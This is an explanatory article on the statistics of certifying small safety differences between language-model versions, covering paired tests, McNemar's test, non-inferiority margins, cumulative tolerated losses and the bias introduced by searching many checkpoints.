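# Confirming small safety differences between model versions when test prompts are clustered

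## Safety rates, their difference and the margin

A safety evaluation of a language model measures how often the model responds harmfully to a chosen set of test prompts. The prompts ask for things the model should refuse or handle with care, such as instructions for making a weapon or help in tracking a former partner. Many are adversarial. Testers may wrap the request in a role-play, translate it into a rare language or append strings of characters that have drawn harmful responses from other models. Prompts that share a technique or template form an attack family. A judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, labels each response safe or unsafe. A model version's unsafe rate is the probability that its response to a prompt from a stated set or population is judged unsafe.

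When developers change a model, they repeat these evaluations and compare the new version with the old one. An early round of safety training may cut the unsafe rate by tens of percentage points, which takes little statistical work to confirm. Between successive versions of a mature model, the difference may be only a point or two, often no larger than the chance variation in the test. A developer or auditor who wants to call the new version safer, or at least not worse by more than some tolerated amount, has to show that chance would rarely produce such good results if the claim were false. The usual design is to explore one part of the evaluation data freely, keep the rest untouched, and then check a single statistical bound on the untouched part. Its weak point is that prompts from the same attack family tend to succeed or fail together, so two thousand prompts can carry much less information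 than two thousand independent ones would.

### What the test estimates

Suppose a developer runs an old and a new version of a model on the same 2,000 prompts, 50 from each of 40 attack families. The judge marks 120 of the old version's responses and 80 of the new version's as unsafe, so the estimated unsafe rates are 6.0% and 4.0%.

Both figures are estimates of the true rates. Another 2,000 prompts written with the same techniques would have given somewhat different counts, and so might a second run on the same prompts, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The standard error, which is the standard deviation of an estimate over many repetitions of the evaluation, measures the typical size of this variation. If the prompts are independent of one another, it is about 0.5 points for the old version's rate and 0.4 points for the new version's.

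The safety gain, D, is the old version's unsafe rate minus the new version's. A positive D means the new version is safer. Here the estimate of D is 2.0 points.

Running both versions on the same prompts makes that estimate more precise. Some prompts are hard for any version and others are easy, and this shared difficulty cancels when the versions are compared prompt by prompt. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) give the reason in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*: the variance of a difference equals the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. The more the two versions fail on the same prompts, the larger the covariance and the smaller the error. In the example, suppose both versions fail on 50 prompts, only the old one fails on 70 and only the new one fails on 30. The last two groups, which make up 100 discordant pairs, alone determine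 the estimated gain: (70 − 30) / 2,000, or 2 points. The standard error of the gain is then about 0.50 points. With a separate set of 2,000 prompts for each version, it would be about 0.69 points, and matching the precision of the paired design would take nearly twice as many prompts per version.

The analyst computes a one-sided lower confidence bound, L, from the estimate and its standard error, using a rule that puts L above the true gain in at most 5% of repetitions. In the example, if the analyst treats the 2,000 prompts as independent, L is the estimate of 2.0 points minus 1.645 standard errors, or about 1.2 points.

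The p-value expresses the same comparison as a probability. To test whether the new version is safer by more than 1 point, the analyst assumes that the true gain is exactly 1 point and calculates how often chance would produce an estimate of 2.0 points or more. Here that probability is about 2%. When the test and the lower bound come from the same method, the p-value is below 5% exactly when the bound is above 1 point. The bound is usually more informative because it also shows by how much the result exceeds 1 point.

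The 5% guarantee describes the procedure over repeated samples, as Zhang and colleagues stress. The 5% is not the probability that this particular version is unsafe, or the error rate among the versions that pass. If a developer submits only bad updates, few will pass, but every certificate issued will be false.

### Three claims from one bound

The developer fixes the margin m, the size of difference that matters, before seeing the confirmation results. The lower bound supports up to three claims, depending on which side of the margin it falls. The table shows these claims for the example, with m set at 1 point. L′ is the corresponding lower bound on how much safer the old version is than the new one.

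| Claim about the new version | Condition | Example, m = 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Safer by more than m | L > m | 1.2 > 1, supported |
| Not worse by more than m | L > −m | 1.2 > −1, supported |
| Worse by more than m | L′ > m | −2.8 > 1 is false, not supported |

Medical statisticians call "not worse by more than m" non-inferiority. If L and L′ are both above −m, that claim can be made in both directions. This is called equivalence, and it means that the two versions differ by less than m.

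A new version can meet the non-inferiority margin even when the data show that it is worse than the old one. For example, if a different upgrade has an estimated loss of 0.5 points and a standard error of 0.2, its L is about −0.8. This clears a margin of −1, so the developer may call the new version not worse by more than a point. But the bound on the other side puts the loss at about 0.2 points or more, so the data also show that the new version is worse. A report that gives only the favourable result misleads its readers.

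The data may also support none of the three claims. For example, an estimated gain of zero with a standard error of 1 point leaves a loss of 1.6 points quite plausible. People often describe such a result as "no significant regression", which wrongly treats a failure to detect harm as evidence against it. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a harm-detection rule, which releases a version unless the data demonstrate harm, from a non-inferiority rule, which releases it only when the data exclude harm. A version passes the harm-detection rule if the estimate *plus* its allowance for error reaches −m, so more noise makes that rule easier to pass. It passes the non-inferiority rule only if the estimate *minus* that allowance reaches −m.

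In the paper's worked case, the true loss on some score is 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. The harm-detection rule then releases the version with a probability of about 56%, and the non-inferiority rule with a probability below 0.1%. In the simulations with 512 examples, a version whose loss only just exceeded the tolerance was released in 93% of trials under the harm-detection rule, 41% when the bare estimate was compared with the tolerance, and 3% under an exact non-inferiority test. With 32 subgroups, each with its own tolerance, the harm-detection rule released the harmful version in 99.7% of trials, because correcting for the many comparisons made harm even harder to demonstrate.

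### Choosing and defending a margin

A margin set in percentage points allows a larger relative increase in unsafe responses when the old version's unsafe rate is low. If the old version fails on 50% of prompts, an increase of one point takes the rate to 51%, a relative increase of 2%. If it fails on 2%, the same one-point increase takes the rate to 3%, a relative increase of 50%. Over 100,000 attempts like those in the test, either increase adds 1,000 unsafe responses. An absolute margin therefore suits someone who counts harmful events, while a relative margin is better for judging how much of the existing protection an update loses.

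A relative margin depends on the old unsafe rate, which is an estimate. If the developer tolerates a proportional increase of r, say 25%, the claim is that (1 + r) times the old unsafe rate, minus the new unsafe rate, is above zero. The analyst can compute a lower bound for that expression. Multiplying 25% by the observed old rate of 6.0% and treating the resulting 1.5 points as a fixed margin would leave out the uncertainty in the margin.

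The best-developed rules for margins come from drug regulation, where a trial often compares a new drug with an established one because giving patients a placebo would be unethical. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), nonbinding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, distinguishes two quantities, M1 and M2. M1 is the entire effect the established drug can be assumed to have over placebo, so a new drug that falls short by that much may have no effect. M2 is the largest clinically acceptable loss of effect, and it can never exceed M1. The sponsor specifies the margin in advance, and the trial has to rule out a loss of that size, normally with a one-sided error of 2.5%, half the 5% used here.

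The approval of reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, is an example of these steps. In pooled placebo-controlled trials, the older drug, streptokinase, reduced mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1 points. M1 was set at the lower limit to be cautious. M2 was half of that, 1.05 points, because of a clinical decision that any new drug must keep at least half of the benefit. The trial ruled out a loss of that size, in this case with a one-sided 95% interval, and the FDA approved the drug. A margin of about one point therefore has a precedent, but it was based on an estimate of the existing treatment's benefit and an explicit judgement about how much of that benefit patients could acceptably lose.

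*Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials*, a 2000 guideline from the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), sets the same upper limit on the margin, which is the smallest effect that the established drug would reliably have in the planned trial. It recommends a suitably conservative margin, chosen using both statistical reasoning and clinical judgement.

For language models, the ceiling barely limits the choice of margin. A model without safety training might fail on 60% of the prompts in the example, which would put the effect of the old version's training at 54 points, and no one would defend a margin anywhere near that. A developer therefore has to justify the margin almost entirely by the counterpart of M2, the loss that users and the public can accept. The FDA guidance also expressly does not cover the use of non-inferiority designs to evaluate a drug's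 safety, so a developer cannot simply cite it as a standard for unsafe responses.

The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) comes closer to the problem. The draft, which was open for comment until May 2026, includes comparisons meant to show that a treatment does not unacceptably raise the risk of an adverse reaction. Under the draft, the margin for these comparisons should be based on how large an increase in risk is acceptable. The draft also rejects the idea that a large effect justifies a large margin, since patients may not be able to give up much of the established drug's benefit, even when it is large. The agency's older guideline on margins, which the draft is to replace, had already acknowledged that the agency could not give a rule for all clinical situations.

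The most direct way to justify a margin for a model is by expected harm. The developer estimates how many attempts of each kind the deployed system will face, multiplies by the tolerated increase in the unsafe rate, and explains why the resulting number of extra unsafe responses is acceptable given their severity. Requests for nerve agents should not have the same margin as requests for rude jokes, and Zhang and colleagues allow for this by giving every subgroup its own tolerance. The number of attempts is the least reliable input, because a test set built to be difficult provides little information about how often real users try each attack.

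A developer might also defend a margin by arguing that two runs of identical model weights can give different unsafe rates, and that every operator already accepts a loss within the range of such reruns. This argument has some force when the model's behaviour really varies, for instance between two hardware configurations that the developer serves to users side by side. It is much weaker when the noise comes from having few prompts. A margin based on that noise would be wider the fewer prompts the test used, and adding prompts would remove the justification for it. Similarly, EMA's draft states that if a trial of feasible size cannot exclude a relevant loss, the sponsor should admit this and not pick an arbitrary margin that the trial can achieve.

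Fixing the margin m in advance matters because m then reflects how large a drop in safety someone considered tolerable. A developer who chooses m after seeing the results can always pick one that the data allow, and so can never fail. With one comparison and one bound, the late choice does not, however, make the bound less reliable. If L is −2.6 points, "not worse by more than 3 points" is as well supported as if the 3 had been chosen a year earlier. EMA's draft strongly discourages setting or changing margins after the fact, because sponsors can hardly show that they did not base the choice on the results.

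### Margins in recent model comparisons

Published comparisons of model versions have so far taken little care over the margin. In *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, Patodiya (2026) compared compressed coding models on 542 programming tasks with a margin of 3 points, and acknowledges choosing it after seeing the data. The verdicts hold for any margin in the narrow range from 2.6 to 3.1 points. The study measures coding ability, where a badly chosen margin leads to a few unsolved tasks.

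*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026), a safety study, uses the same 3-point margin. It examined a technique for speeding up text generation, in which a small draft model proposes the next words and the larger target model verifies them. The concern was that an unsafe draft model might make the output less safe. Kadadekar ran target models with and without the technique on the same 953 prompts, which covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, social bias and truthfulness, along with two tests of general knowledge. Pattern-matching classifiers and a language-model judge scored the core results. Equivalence required the difference on each task to lie within plus or minus 3 points, and 25 of 27 core comparisons passed. The other two were on general-knowledge tests where both arms scored 100%, which made the estimated standard error zero and caused the interval method to fail.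 The main text does not justify the 3-point margin in terms of harm.

The strongest evidence in the study hardly depends on that margin. With random sampling turned off, a draft model trained to prefer harmful answers produced byte-for-byte the same output as the ordinary draft model across 4,006 samples. The difference on those prompts is zero, so no interval is needed. In the core comparison of a looser verification rule, each pair of models had different safety results on only 2 to 4 of the 953 paired prompts. When so few results differ, pairing can make small differences measurable.

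Kadadekar also changed the number format used in the models' arithmetic, which altered roughly half to two-thirds of the outputs. On one jailbreak test the measured rate moved by 2.7 points, which the study reports as a pass at the 3-point margin. That pass requires an allowance for error of under 0.3 points. Even if all 4,006 samples for that model pair had come from this one test, and every changed verdict had gone the same way, the 5% bound would have reached about 3.1 points. The test has only 120 distinct prompts, and Kadadekar puts the smallest difference that a single comparison could detect at 7.4 to 8.3 points, so the pass is hard to reconcile with the amount of data behind it.

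The same study shows the danger of lacking what drug regulators call assay sensitivity, the ability of a test to show a difference if there is one. Two of the three target models already refused 97% or 98% of the plainly harmful requests, and Kadadekar notes that these comparisons had almost no power. Weak prompts keep a developer from showing superiority but make non-inferiority easier to show, because two versions look alike on prompts that both handle safely. The FDA warns sponsors that careless conduct biases a trial towards non-inferiority for the same reason. A developer who certifies "not worse" should therefore show that the prompts could have exposed a worse version, for example by running them on a model known to be less safe.

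### Tolerated losses add up

A non-inferiority certificate compares a version only with its immediate predecessor, so small losses can add up. Suppose the developer in the example releases the version with a true unsafe rate of 4%, and then five successors, each correctly certified as less than 1 point worse than the one before. The fifth successor could still have an unsafe rate of nearly 9%, more than double the starting rate and well above the 6% of the version that the developer had replaced as less safe. In symbols, if each gain is above −m, the sum of five gains is only guaranteed to be above −5m.

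Whether the losses would accumulate like this depends on why they occur, which the certificates cannot show. If updates raise and lower the unsafe rate at random, the gains and losses partly cancel. But the losses add up if each update gives up a little safety to improve something else, such as reducing refusals of harmless requests. A developer under commercial pressure then has a reason to use the whole tolerance each time.

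The release procedure that Zhang and colleagues propose has this limit because it compares each candidate with the incumbent, the model currently in service. The developer can avoid the limit by comparing every later release with the same reference version. If each release must be shown to be no more than 1 point worse than the reference, the total permitted loss stays at 1 point however many releases follow. The developer may move the reference forward when a new version is shown to be safer than the old reference, but not when it is shown only to be non-inferior.

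Keeping a reference means keeping its weights and serving software usable and running it on the same prompts, under the same judge, as each new release. As versions drift apart, they will probably share fewer failures, which reduces the covariance and so the benefit of pairing. The alternative is to divide the total tolerance among the releases, but a tolerance of a fifth of a point per release, instead of one point, requires a standard error five times smaller and so roughly 25 times as many prompts.

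### What system cards report

Developers publish most of their version-to-version safety comparisons in system cards, which accompany a model's release and cover many separate tests. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (7 October 2026) has separate pages for jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks, prompt injection, mental health, responses to users under 18 and other topics. With so many comparisons, some rates will rise or fall slightly by chance.

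Recent system cards from Anthropic describe such changes in words. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a slightly lower rate of harmless responses to single requests than for Claude Opus 5, mainly on questions about illegal substances. In longer conversations, the new model did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. Its results on election integrity were slightly lower but "within the margin of error". The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, describes their standard safety evaluation results as mixed compared with Mythos 5.

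"Within the margin of error" means only that the test did not detect a loss. To claim non-inferiority, the developer must also state what loss would have been unacceptable and show that the lower bound excludes it. None of these summary statements includes a tolerated loss or a count of discordant prompts.

In an older card, Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 98.76% (± 0.29%) for Claude Opus 4.1, against 97.27% (± 0.43%) for Claude Opus 4, and described slight improvements. The unsafe rate therefore fell from 2.73% to 1.24%, a drop of about 1.5 points, or more than half. Whether these results support "safer by more than 1 point" depends on what the ± means. Assuming the two results are independent, the lower bound on the difference is 1.05 points if each ± is half the width of a 95% interval, which is just above the margin, but 0.64 points if each ± is one standard error, which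 is well below it. The paired outcomes would allow a more precise calculation because they show how often the two models failed on the same prompts.

In *SURE*, Han, Jung and Lee propose a review procedure that would record such information. It uses a frozen set of prompts, a declared judge, an exact paired test and a short audit card with the paired counts. They tried it on 10 pairs of models with 12 judges. Replacing the default test with another paired test changed the verdict in only 1 of 96 comparisons. The choice of judge mattered far more. Depending on the pair of models, anywhere from none to 11 of the 12 judges produced labels that led to a blocked release.

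## The one-sided lower bound when prompts are independent

Suppose the developer now runs both versions on confirmation data, 2,000 prompts whose outcomes nobody saw while choosing the claim. They come from 20 attack families of 100 prompts each, instead of the 40 families of 50 assumed so far, and the counts come out the same as before:

| | New version safe | New version unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
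| Old version safe | 1,850 | 30 | 1,880 |
| Old version unsafe | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| Total | 1,920 | 80 | 2,000 |

We also assume that the prompts are independent, meaning that a change in the outcome of one prompt gives no information about any other. Prompts from the same attack family are rarely independent, so the resulting bounds are a best case.

### From paired outcomes to a bound

The analyst scores each prompt +1 if only the old version was unsafe (a gain), −1 if only the new version was unsafe (a loss), and 0 if both received the same label. The average score is the estimated safety gain of 2.0 points, and only discordant pairs can make it nonzero.

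The standard error comes from the same counts. The square of a score is 1 for a discordant pair and 0 otherwise, so the average square is 100 / 2,000 = 0.05. Subtracting the square of the average, 0.0004, leaves a variance of 0.0496 per prompt. Dividing by 2,000 and taking the square root gives 0.00498, or about 0.50 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired standard error whenever two models answer the same questions, and treats the questions as independent draws from a much larger, unseen population.

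By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores is roughly normally distributed around its true value. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, so the lower bound uses 1.645 as its multiplier. L is 1.18 points, only 0.18 points above the margin of 1 point.

The same net gain gives a weaker bound when more prompts change in both directions. With 40 gains and no losses, the estimate would still be 2.0 points and L would be about 1.5. With 300 gains and 260 losses, L would fall below 0.1 points.

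Real model versions can show this much movement in both directions. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) tested two pairs of small open models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions in physics, law, psychology and economics, sampling ten answers per question from each model. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, average accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but 306 questions became easier for the model and 254 became harder by more than random variation between samples could explain. The median change among these 560 questions was nine answers out of ten. Qwen 3 improved in three subjects and got worse in law. Llama 3.1 gained 1.6 points on Llama 3 overall and got worse in physics, but the paper gives two conflicting counts of changed questions for that pair (426 and 591), so the Qwen figures are the better guide.

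These are knowledge tests of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and results on safety prompts may change less. The study does show that a net change reveals little about the gains and losses behind it. In the running example, 30 prompts drew an unsafe response only from the new version, and a lower bound on the average gain cannot rule out a real loss on one kind of request.

A developer should also not treat the 70 gains as a list of repaired prompts, because some may be random flips. In the Llama comparison, Cacioli checked one answer per question, generated without random sampling, against ten sampled answers. Of the 329 questions whose single answer changed between right and wrong, 83 showed no reliable change over ten samples. The single answers also missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes. Random flips do not bias the estimated gain if the test samples answers as the deployed system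 does, but they add discordant pairs, which increase the standard error.

### McNemar's test has no margin

The usual significance test for such data dates from 1947, when the statistician Quinn McNemar observed that only discordant pairs bear on whether two paired proportions differ. If the two versions have the same unsafe rate, a discordant pair is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The chance of at least 70 gains in 100 discordant pairs is then about 0.004%, so the data are strong evidence that the new version is safer.

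With many pairs, the analyst can replace the coin-toss calculation with an approximate statistic given in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). It is the difference between the two counts divided by the square root of their sum, here 40 / √100 = 4. Dividing the estimated gain by its standard error gives 2.0 / 0.498 = 4.02. The two differ slightly because McNemar's test uses a variance calculated as if the true gain were zero, which leaves out the step of subtracting the squared average. In large samples, the analyst will therefore conclude that the new version is safer in nearly the same cases whether they use the test or check that the lower bound is above zero.

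Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, used the exact one-sided version of the test to look for accuracy losses in compressed or sped-up models. They compared each model with its original on up to 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. They combined the benchmarks in three ways: pooling all discordant pairs, testing the largest standardised drop, and combining the separate p-values by Fisher's method. They called a loss significant if any of the three resulting p-values was below 5%, which can raise the overall false-alarm rate to as much as 15%.

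Rerunning the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, or moving it to different hardware or serving software, changed the result on 1.3% to 2.8% of questions. None of these four theoretically lossless variants showed a significant loss of accuracy. Running the attention calculations and their stored data in 8-bit numbers changed 9.0% of results and lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, with a pooled p-value of about 0.00002. Another 8-bit variant changed 8.7% of results but lost no accuracy. The number of changed results is a poor sign of degradation because gains may offset losses.

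The results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama show why a test of "no difference" cannot replace a test against a margin. The procedure flagged one 8-bit variant, which lost 0.29 points with a standard error of 0.14. If the questions are independent, the upper 95% bound on that loss is about 0.52 points, so a developer who tolerates a loss of 1 point could certify the variant as non-inferior. The procedure did not flag a second variant, which lost 0.20 points with a standard error of 0.13, but the upper bound on its loss is about 0.41 points, so a developer who tolerates a loss of only 0.3 points could not certify it.

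The number of concordant prompts also affects whether the gain exceeds a margin, although McNemar's test ignores it. If the developer added 18,000 easy prompts that both versions handled safely, the discordant prompts would still split 70 to 30 and the p-value would not change. But the estimated gain would fall from 2.0 to 0.2 points, far below the margin.

Kübler and colleagues use this property to reduce testing by dropping questions whose results are unlikely to change. They ran the original model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose result never varied. Removing these questions kept 2,116 of the 2,472 changes in one compressed version. This works well for detecting some loss, but a margin in percentage points refers to the full set, so the developer would have to convert the result back to that set. Assuming no change among the removed questions would miss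 356 changes, or 14% of them.

A non-zero margin also changes the probability that a discordant pair is a gain. If the true gain is m and the versions differ on a share ψ of prompts, this probability is (ψ + m) / (2ψ). When m is zero, it is one half for every ψ, which is why McNemar's test can be exact. With a margin of 1 point, it is 60% if ψ is 5%, and the chance of at least 70 gains in 100 discordant pairs is about 2.5%. But it is 62.5% if ψ is 4% and 58% if ψ is 6%. The analyst does not know the true ψ, so a test against a margin has to account for that uncertainty.

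### Other constructions of the bound

The paired score method estimates ψ separately for each gain under test. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) describes Nam's version of the test as a standard for planning non-inferiority studies with paired yes-or-no outcomes. The matching interval is Tango's. When the gain under test is zero, the test reduces to McNemar's. To test a gain of 1 point, the analyst finds the best-fitting rates of gains and losses that differ by exactly 1 point, here 2.9% and 1.9%. These rates give a standard error of 0.49 points, so the observed gain is 2.04 standard errors above 1 point and the p-value is about 2%. The lower bound is the smallest gain that the test does not reject at the 5% level, which is 1.19 points in the example. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in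 the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a closed formula for the best-fitting rates, so the calculation takes only a few lines of code.

Other approximations give nearly the same answer. The Bonett–Price adjustment, which *Inference for Hit Enrichment Curves, with Applications to Drug Discovery* (2019) applies to paired data, adds one to each discordant count and two to the total before using the ordinary formula. This adjustment gives 1.17 points. According to *A Unified Approach for Constructing Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Tests Using h-function* (2021), Tango recommended his own interval for large differences and two intervals by Newcombe for small ones. Newcombe's method based on Wilson intervals gives about 1.2 points here.

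All these methods rely on a normal approximation. The Clopper–Pearson method instead uses exact binomial probabilities to bound a single rate. The analyst computes a lower bound on the rate of gains and an upper bound on the rate of losses, allowing each a 2.5% chance of error. By the Bonferroni rule, the chance that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of the two, or 5%. With 70 gains and 30 losses in 2,000 prompts, the lower bound on the rate of gains is 2.74% and the upper bound on the rate of losses is 2.13%. Subtracting the second from the first gives a lower bound on the safety gain of about 0.6 points. This is enough to confirm that the new version is safer than the old one, but not that it is safer by more than 1 point.

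The exact method is so conservative because it allows for an unusually high count of gains and an unusually low count of losses at the same time. The normal approximation takes into account that the two seldom coincide. Less conservative exact intervals exist, such as the one in the software package ExactCIdiff, and *A Unified Approach for Constructing Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Tests Using h-function* describes a way to modify an approximate interval step by step until it is exact.

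Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer*, chose the Clopper–Pearson and Bonferroni combination for a preregistered comparison they have not yet run. They will test whether changes to a model's prompts or context make its explanations of security flaws more faithful to the evidence. A change can become the default only if the lower bound exceeds a threshold fixed in advance, and they commit to reporting inconclusive results as inconclusive. They also allow a change as an optional setting if the estimate alone exceeds the threshold. This standard is much weaker because a change whose true benefit only equals the threshold would pass about half the time.

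Hoeffding's inequality also avoids the normal approximation, and uses only the fact that every score lies between −1 and +1. Zhang and colleagues use it as the general-purpose version of their release test. The allowance for error is √(2 ln(1/0.05) / n), or 5.5 points for 2,000 prompts, which puts L at −3.5 points. The allowance is this large because the inequality must hold even if the two versions disagree on every prompt, which would give a variance of 1 per prompt. The variance in the example is about 0.05. Cutting the allowance to 1 point would take about 60,000 prompts.

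| Method | Lower bound (points) | Safer by more than 1 point? | What it needs besides independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 1.18 | Yes | Enough discordant pairs |
| Paired score | 1.19 | Yes | Enough discordant pairs, though it copes better with small counts |
| Clopper–Pearson with Bonferroni | 0.60 | No | Outcomes with only two possible labels |
| Hoeffding | −3.5 | No | Scores within a known range |

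Whether the data support the certificate thus depends on the method, so the developer has to choose the method before seeing the outcomes. With around 100 discordant pairs, the normal approximation is reasonable, because skewness and the discreteness of the counts probably move its true error rate by no more than about half a percentage point from 5%. An auditor who insists on a guarantee for every sample size has to accept a more conservative bound or pay for more prompts.

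When the test set is small, the Hoeffding bound can be too loose to certify any update. Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, with a tolerated loss of 3 points and 35 to 37 test images per digit. With that many images, the Hoeffding allowance is about 41 points. Every proposed update failed, including those from a second experiment in which further training had raised average accuracy.

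### Few unsafe responses

The accuracy of the normal approximation depends on the number of discordant pairs, which can be small even in a large test. Suppose that across 2,000 prompts the old version fails three times and the new one never fails. The estimated gain is 0.15 percentage points with a standard error of 0.087, which puts L just above zero and suggests that the new version is safer. But if the two versions were equally safe, three discordant pairs would all favor the new one with a probability of 12.5%. The Clopper–Pearson and Bonferroni bound is about −0.15 percentage points.

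*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a case where two methods disagreed. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in two modes, a 95% bootstrap interval, computed by repeatedly resampling the observed pairs, lay just above zero. The exact two-sided McNemar test gave a p-value of 0.0535, just short of significance. The paper reports both results and treats the comparisons as exploratory, which is sensible when the conclusion depends on the method.

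*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) found the exact test too conservative, while the approximate versions often exceeded their stated error rate. It favours a compromise, the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. For three gains and no losses, the mid-p test gives a p-value of 6.25%. It does not guarantee the 5% limit, so a certificate that must meet the limit at every sample size still needs an exact method.

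Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue more broadly against using the normal approximation in small evaluations. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and counted how often each interval contained the true value. For a single model and 100 questions, the normal approximation's nominal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every question right or every question wrong, this interval shrinks to a point, as if there were no uncertainty. In paired comparisons with small samples, intervals from both the normal approximation and the bootstrap also contained the true value much less often than their nominal rate.

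They recommend Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with a prior, an assumed distribution of true accuracies. In the main simulations, they drew the true values from that same prior, which guarantees correct coverage on average over those values. In further tests with mismatched priors, Bayesian coverage was generally no worse than that of the normal approximation. But a safety certificate's error rate has to stay below 5% for any true gain that misses the margin, not just on average, and this includes cases where both unsafe rates are close to zero. The study is therefore stronger evidence against the normal approximation in small tests than for a Bayesian bound in certification.

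If there are no discordant pairs, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of zero and L equals zero, however few prompts the developer used, so the new version would pass a non-inferiority test with any positive margin. An exact bound depends on the number of prompts. With no losses in 2,000 prompts, the true rate of losses is below 0.15% at the one-sided 95% level. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), Claude Opus 4.7 had no failures in 40 scenarios, and the exact two-sided 95% interval for its failure probability extends to 8.8%.

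A handful of discordant pairs can support non-inferiority even when a difference test is useless. In Kadadekar's comparison of a looser verification rule, each model pair disagreed on only 2 to 4 of 953 prompts, and the exact McNemar p-values were 0.5, 0.625 and 1.0. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.5 with two discordant pairs and 0.125 with four, so the test could not have found a significant difference. Even if all four disagreements had been losses, an exact one-sided bound would still put the true loss below 1 percentage point, provided the prompts were independent.

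### Failing to find harm is not a certificate

A developer who releases a model because McNemar's test finds no significant loss is applying the harm-detection rule, which is easier to pass when the data are noisy. The simulation by Zhang and colleagues shows why that rule fails so badly when a model must pass on many separate slices (subgroups of the evaluation, such as languages or types of request).

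Each simulated slice had 512 observations, each a score difference of +0.2 or −0.2. The tolerated average loss was 0.02. In the harmful scenario, one slice had a true loss of 0.022 and every other slice had a gain of 0.08. Across 20,000 trials with 32 slices, this model was released in 2.6% of trials under the exact non-inferiority test and in 99.7% under the harm-detection rule.

The decision thresholds explain the gap. When the loss exactly equals the tolerance, about 230 of a slice's 512 differences should be positive. The harm-detection rule, after its correction for 32 comparisons, blocks the model only if some slice has about 196 or fewer. The non-inferiority test releases the model only if every slice has about 250 or more. The harmful slice's count usually falls between those limits, where the result is inconclusive, so the harm-detection rule releases the model and the non-inferiority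 test does not.

The non-inferiority test needs no correction for the number of slices. A harmful model is released only if it passes the test on the slice where it exceeds the tolerance, and the chance of that is at most 5% however the other slices perform. A stricter version that divided the 5% among the 32 slices released the harmful model in only 0.05% of trials, far below the target, but the added strictness makes good updates harder to certify.

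Even without a correction, a safe model has to pass the test on every slice. In the scenario where the new model is better by 0.01 on every slice, the exact test should pass it about 96% of the time with one slice, but only about a quarter of the time with 32 independent slices. A developer who wants separate guarantees for many kinds of request therefore needs more data for each kind.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the 32-slice simulation with half or all of the observations correlated across slices, and the false-release rate stayed below 5%. Their proof allows any dependence between slices but requires the examples within each slice to be independent. They warn that examples that share documents, writers or annotation batches may not be.

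## Discovery data, confirmation data and the lock

The lower bound keeps its 5% error rate only if the developer chooses the claim without looking at the outcomes used to calculate the bound. But a developer usually saves several checkpoints, which are copies of the new model at different stages of training, compares each with the old version on many kinds of prompt, and bases the claim on whichever comparison looks best.

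### Why searching exaggerates a difference

Every estimated gain is the true gain plus an error, so the largest estimate tends to include a large positive error. Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints, none of them safer than the old version, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.5 points. If the errors are independent, the largest estimated gain will average 0.93 points, and there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 lower bounds will be above zero. Checkpoints compared with the same old version on the same prompts share part of their error, which reduces the effect. If the correlation between errors is 0.5, the largest estimated gain still averages 0.66 points.

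Picking the best checkpoint also exaggerates real improvements. Suppose the true gains of the 20 checkpoints vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the measurement errors are independent with the same standard deviation. The checkpoint with the largest measured gain will then show a gain of about 1.3 points on average, while its true gain will average about 0.7. Searching over attack families, languages or ways of wording the claim has the same effect. This exaggeration can account for all of a difference of one or two points, though it hardly matters for a difference of 20.

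Zhang and colleagues simulated such a search with up to 100 candidate models, all of them harmful because each had a true loss of 0.0205 on the score scale, above the tolerance of 0.02. Every candidate took an ordinary 5% non-inferiority test on 2,048 observations. A single candidate had a slightly under 4% chance of passing, but when any pass among the 100 was enough for release, a harmful model was released in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% significance level by the number of candidates cut this to 3.0%. Choosing one candidate on separate development data before testing it also kept the rate within the target. The simulation gave each candidate independent observations. Neighbouring checkpoints behave more alike, so a real search of the same size would probably inflate the error less.

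Automated searches run by language models have the same problem. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used AI agents to look for patterns in other models' behaviour. One task was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and another was to find when an image generator tends to produce cats of a certain colour. The five basic search methods relied on the agent's judgement, without statistical tests. Madras and colleagues tried to replicate each reported pattern with 100 new queries and estimated that the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported patterns that are not real, was between 0.4 and 0.95, depending on the method.

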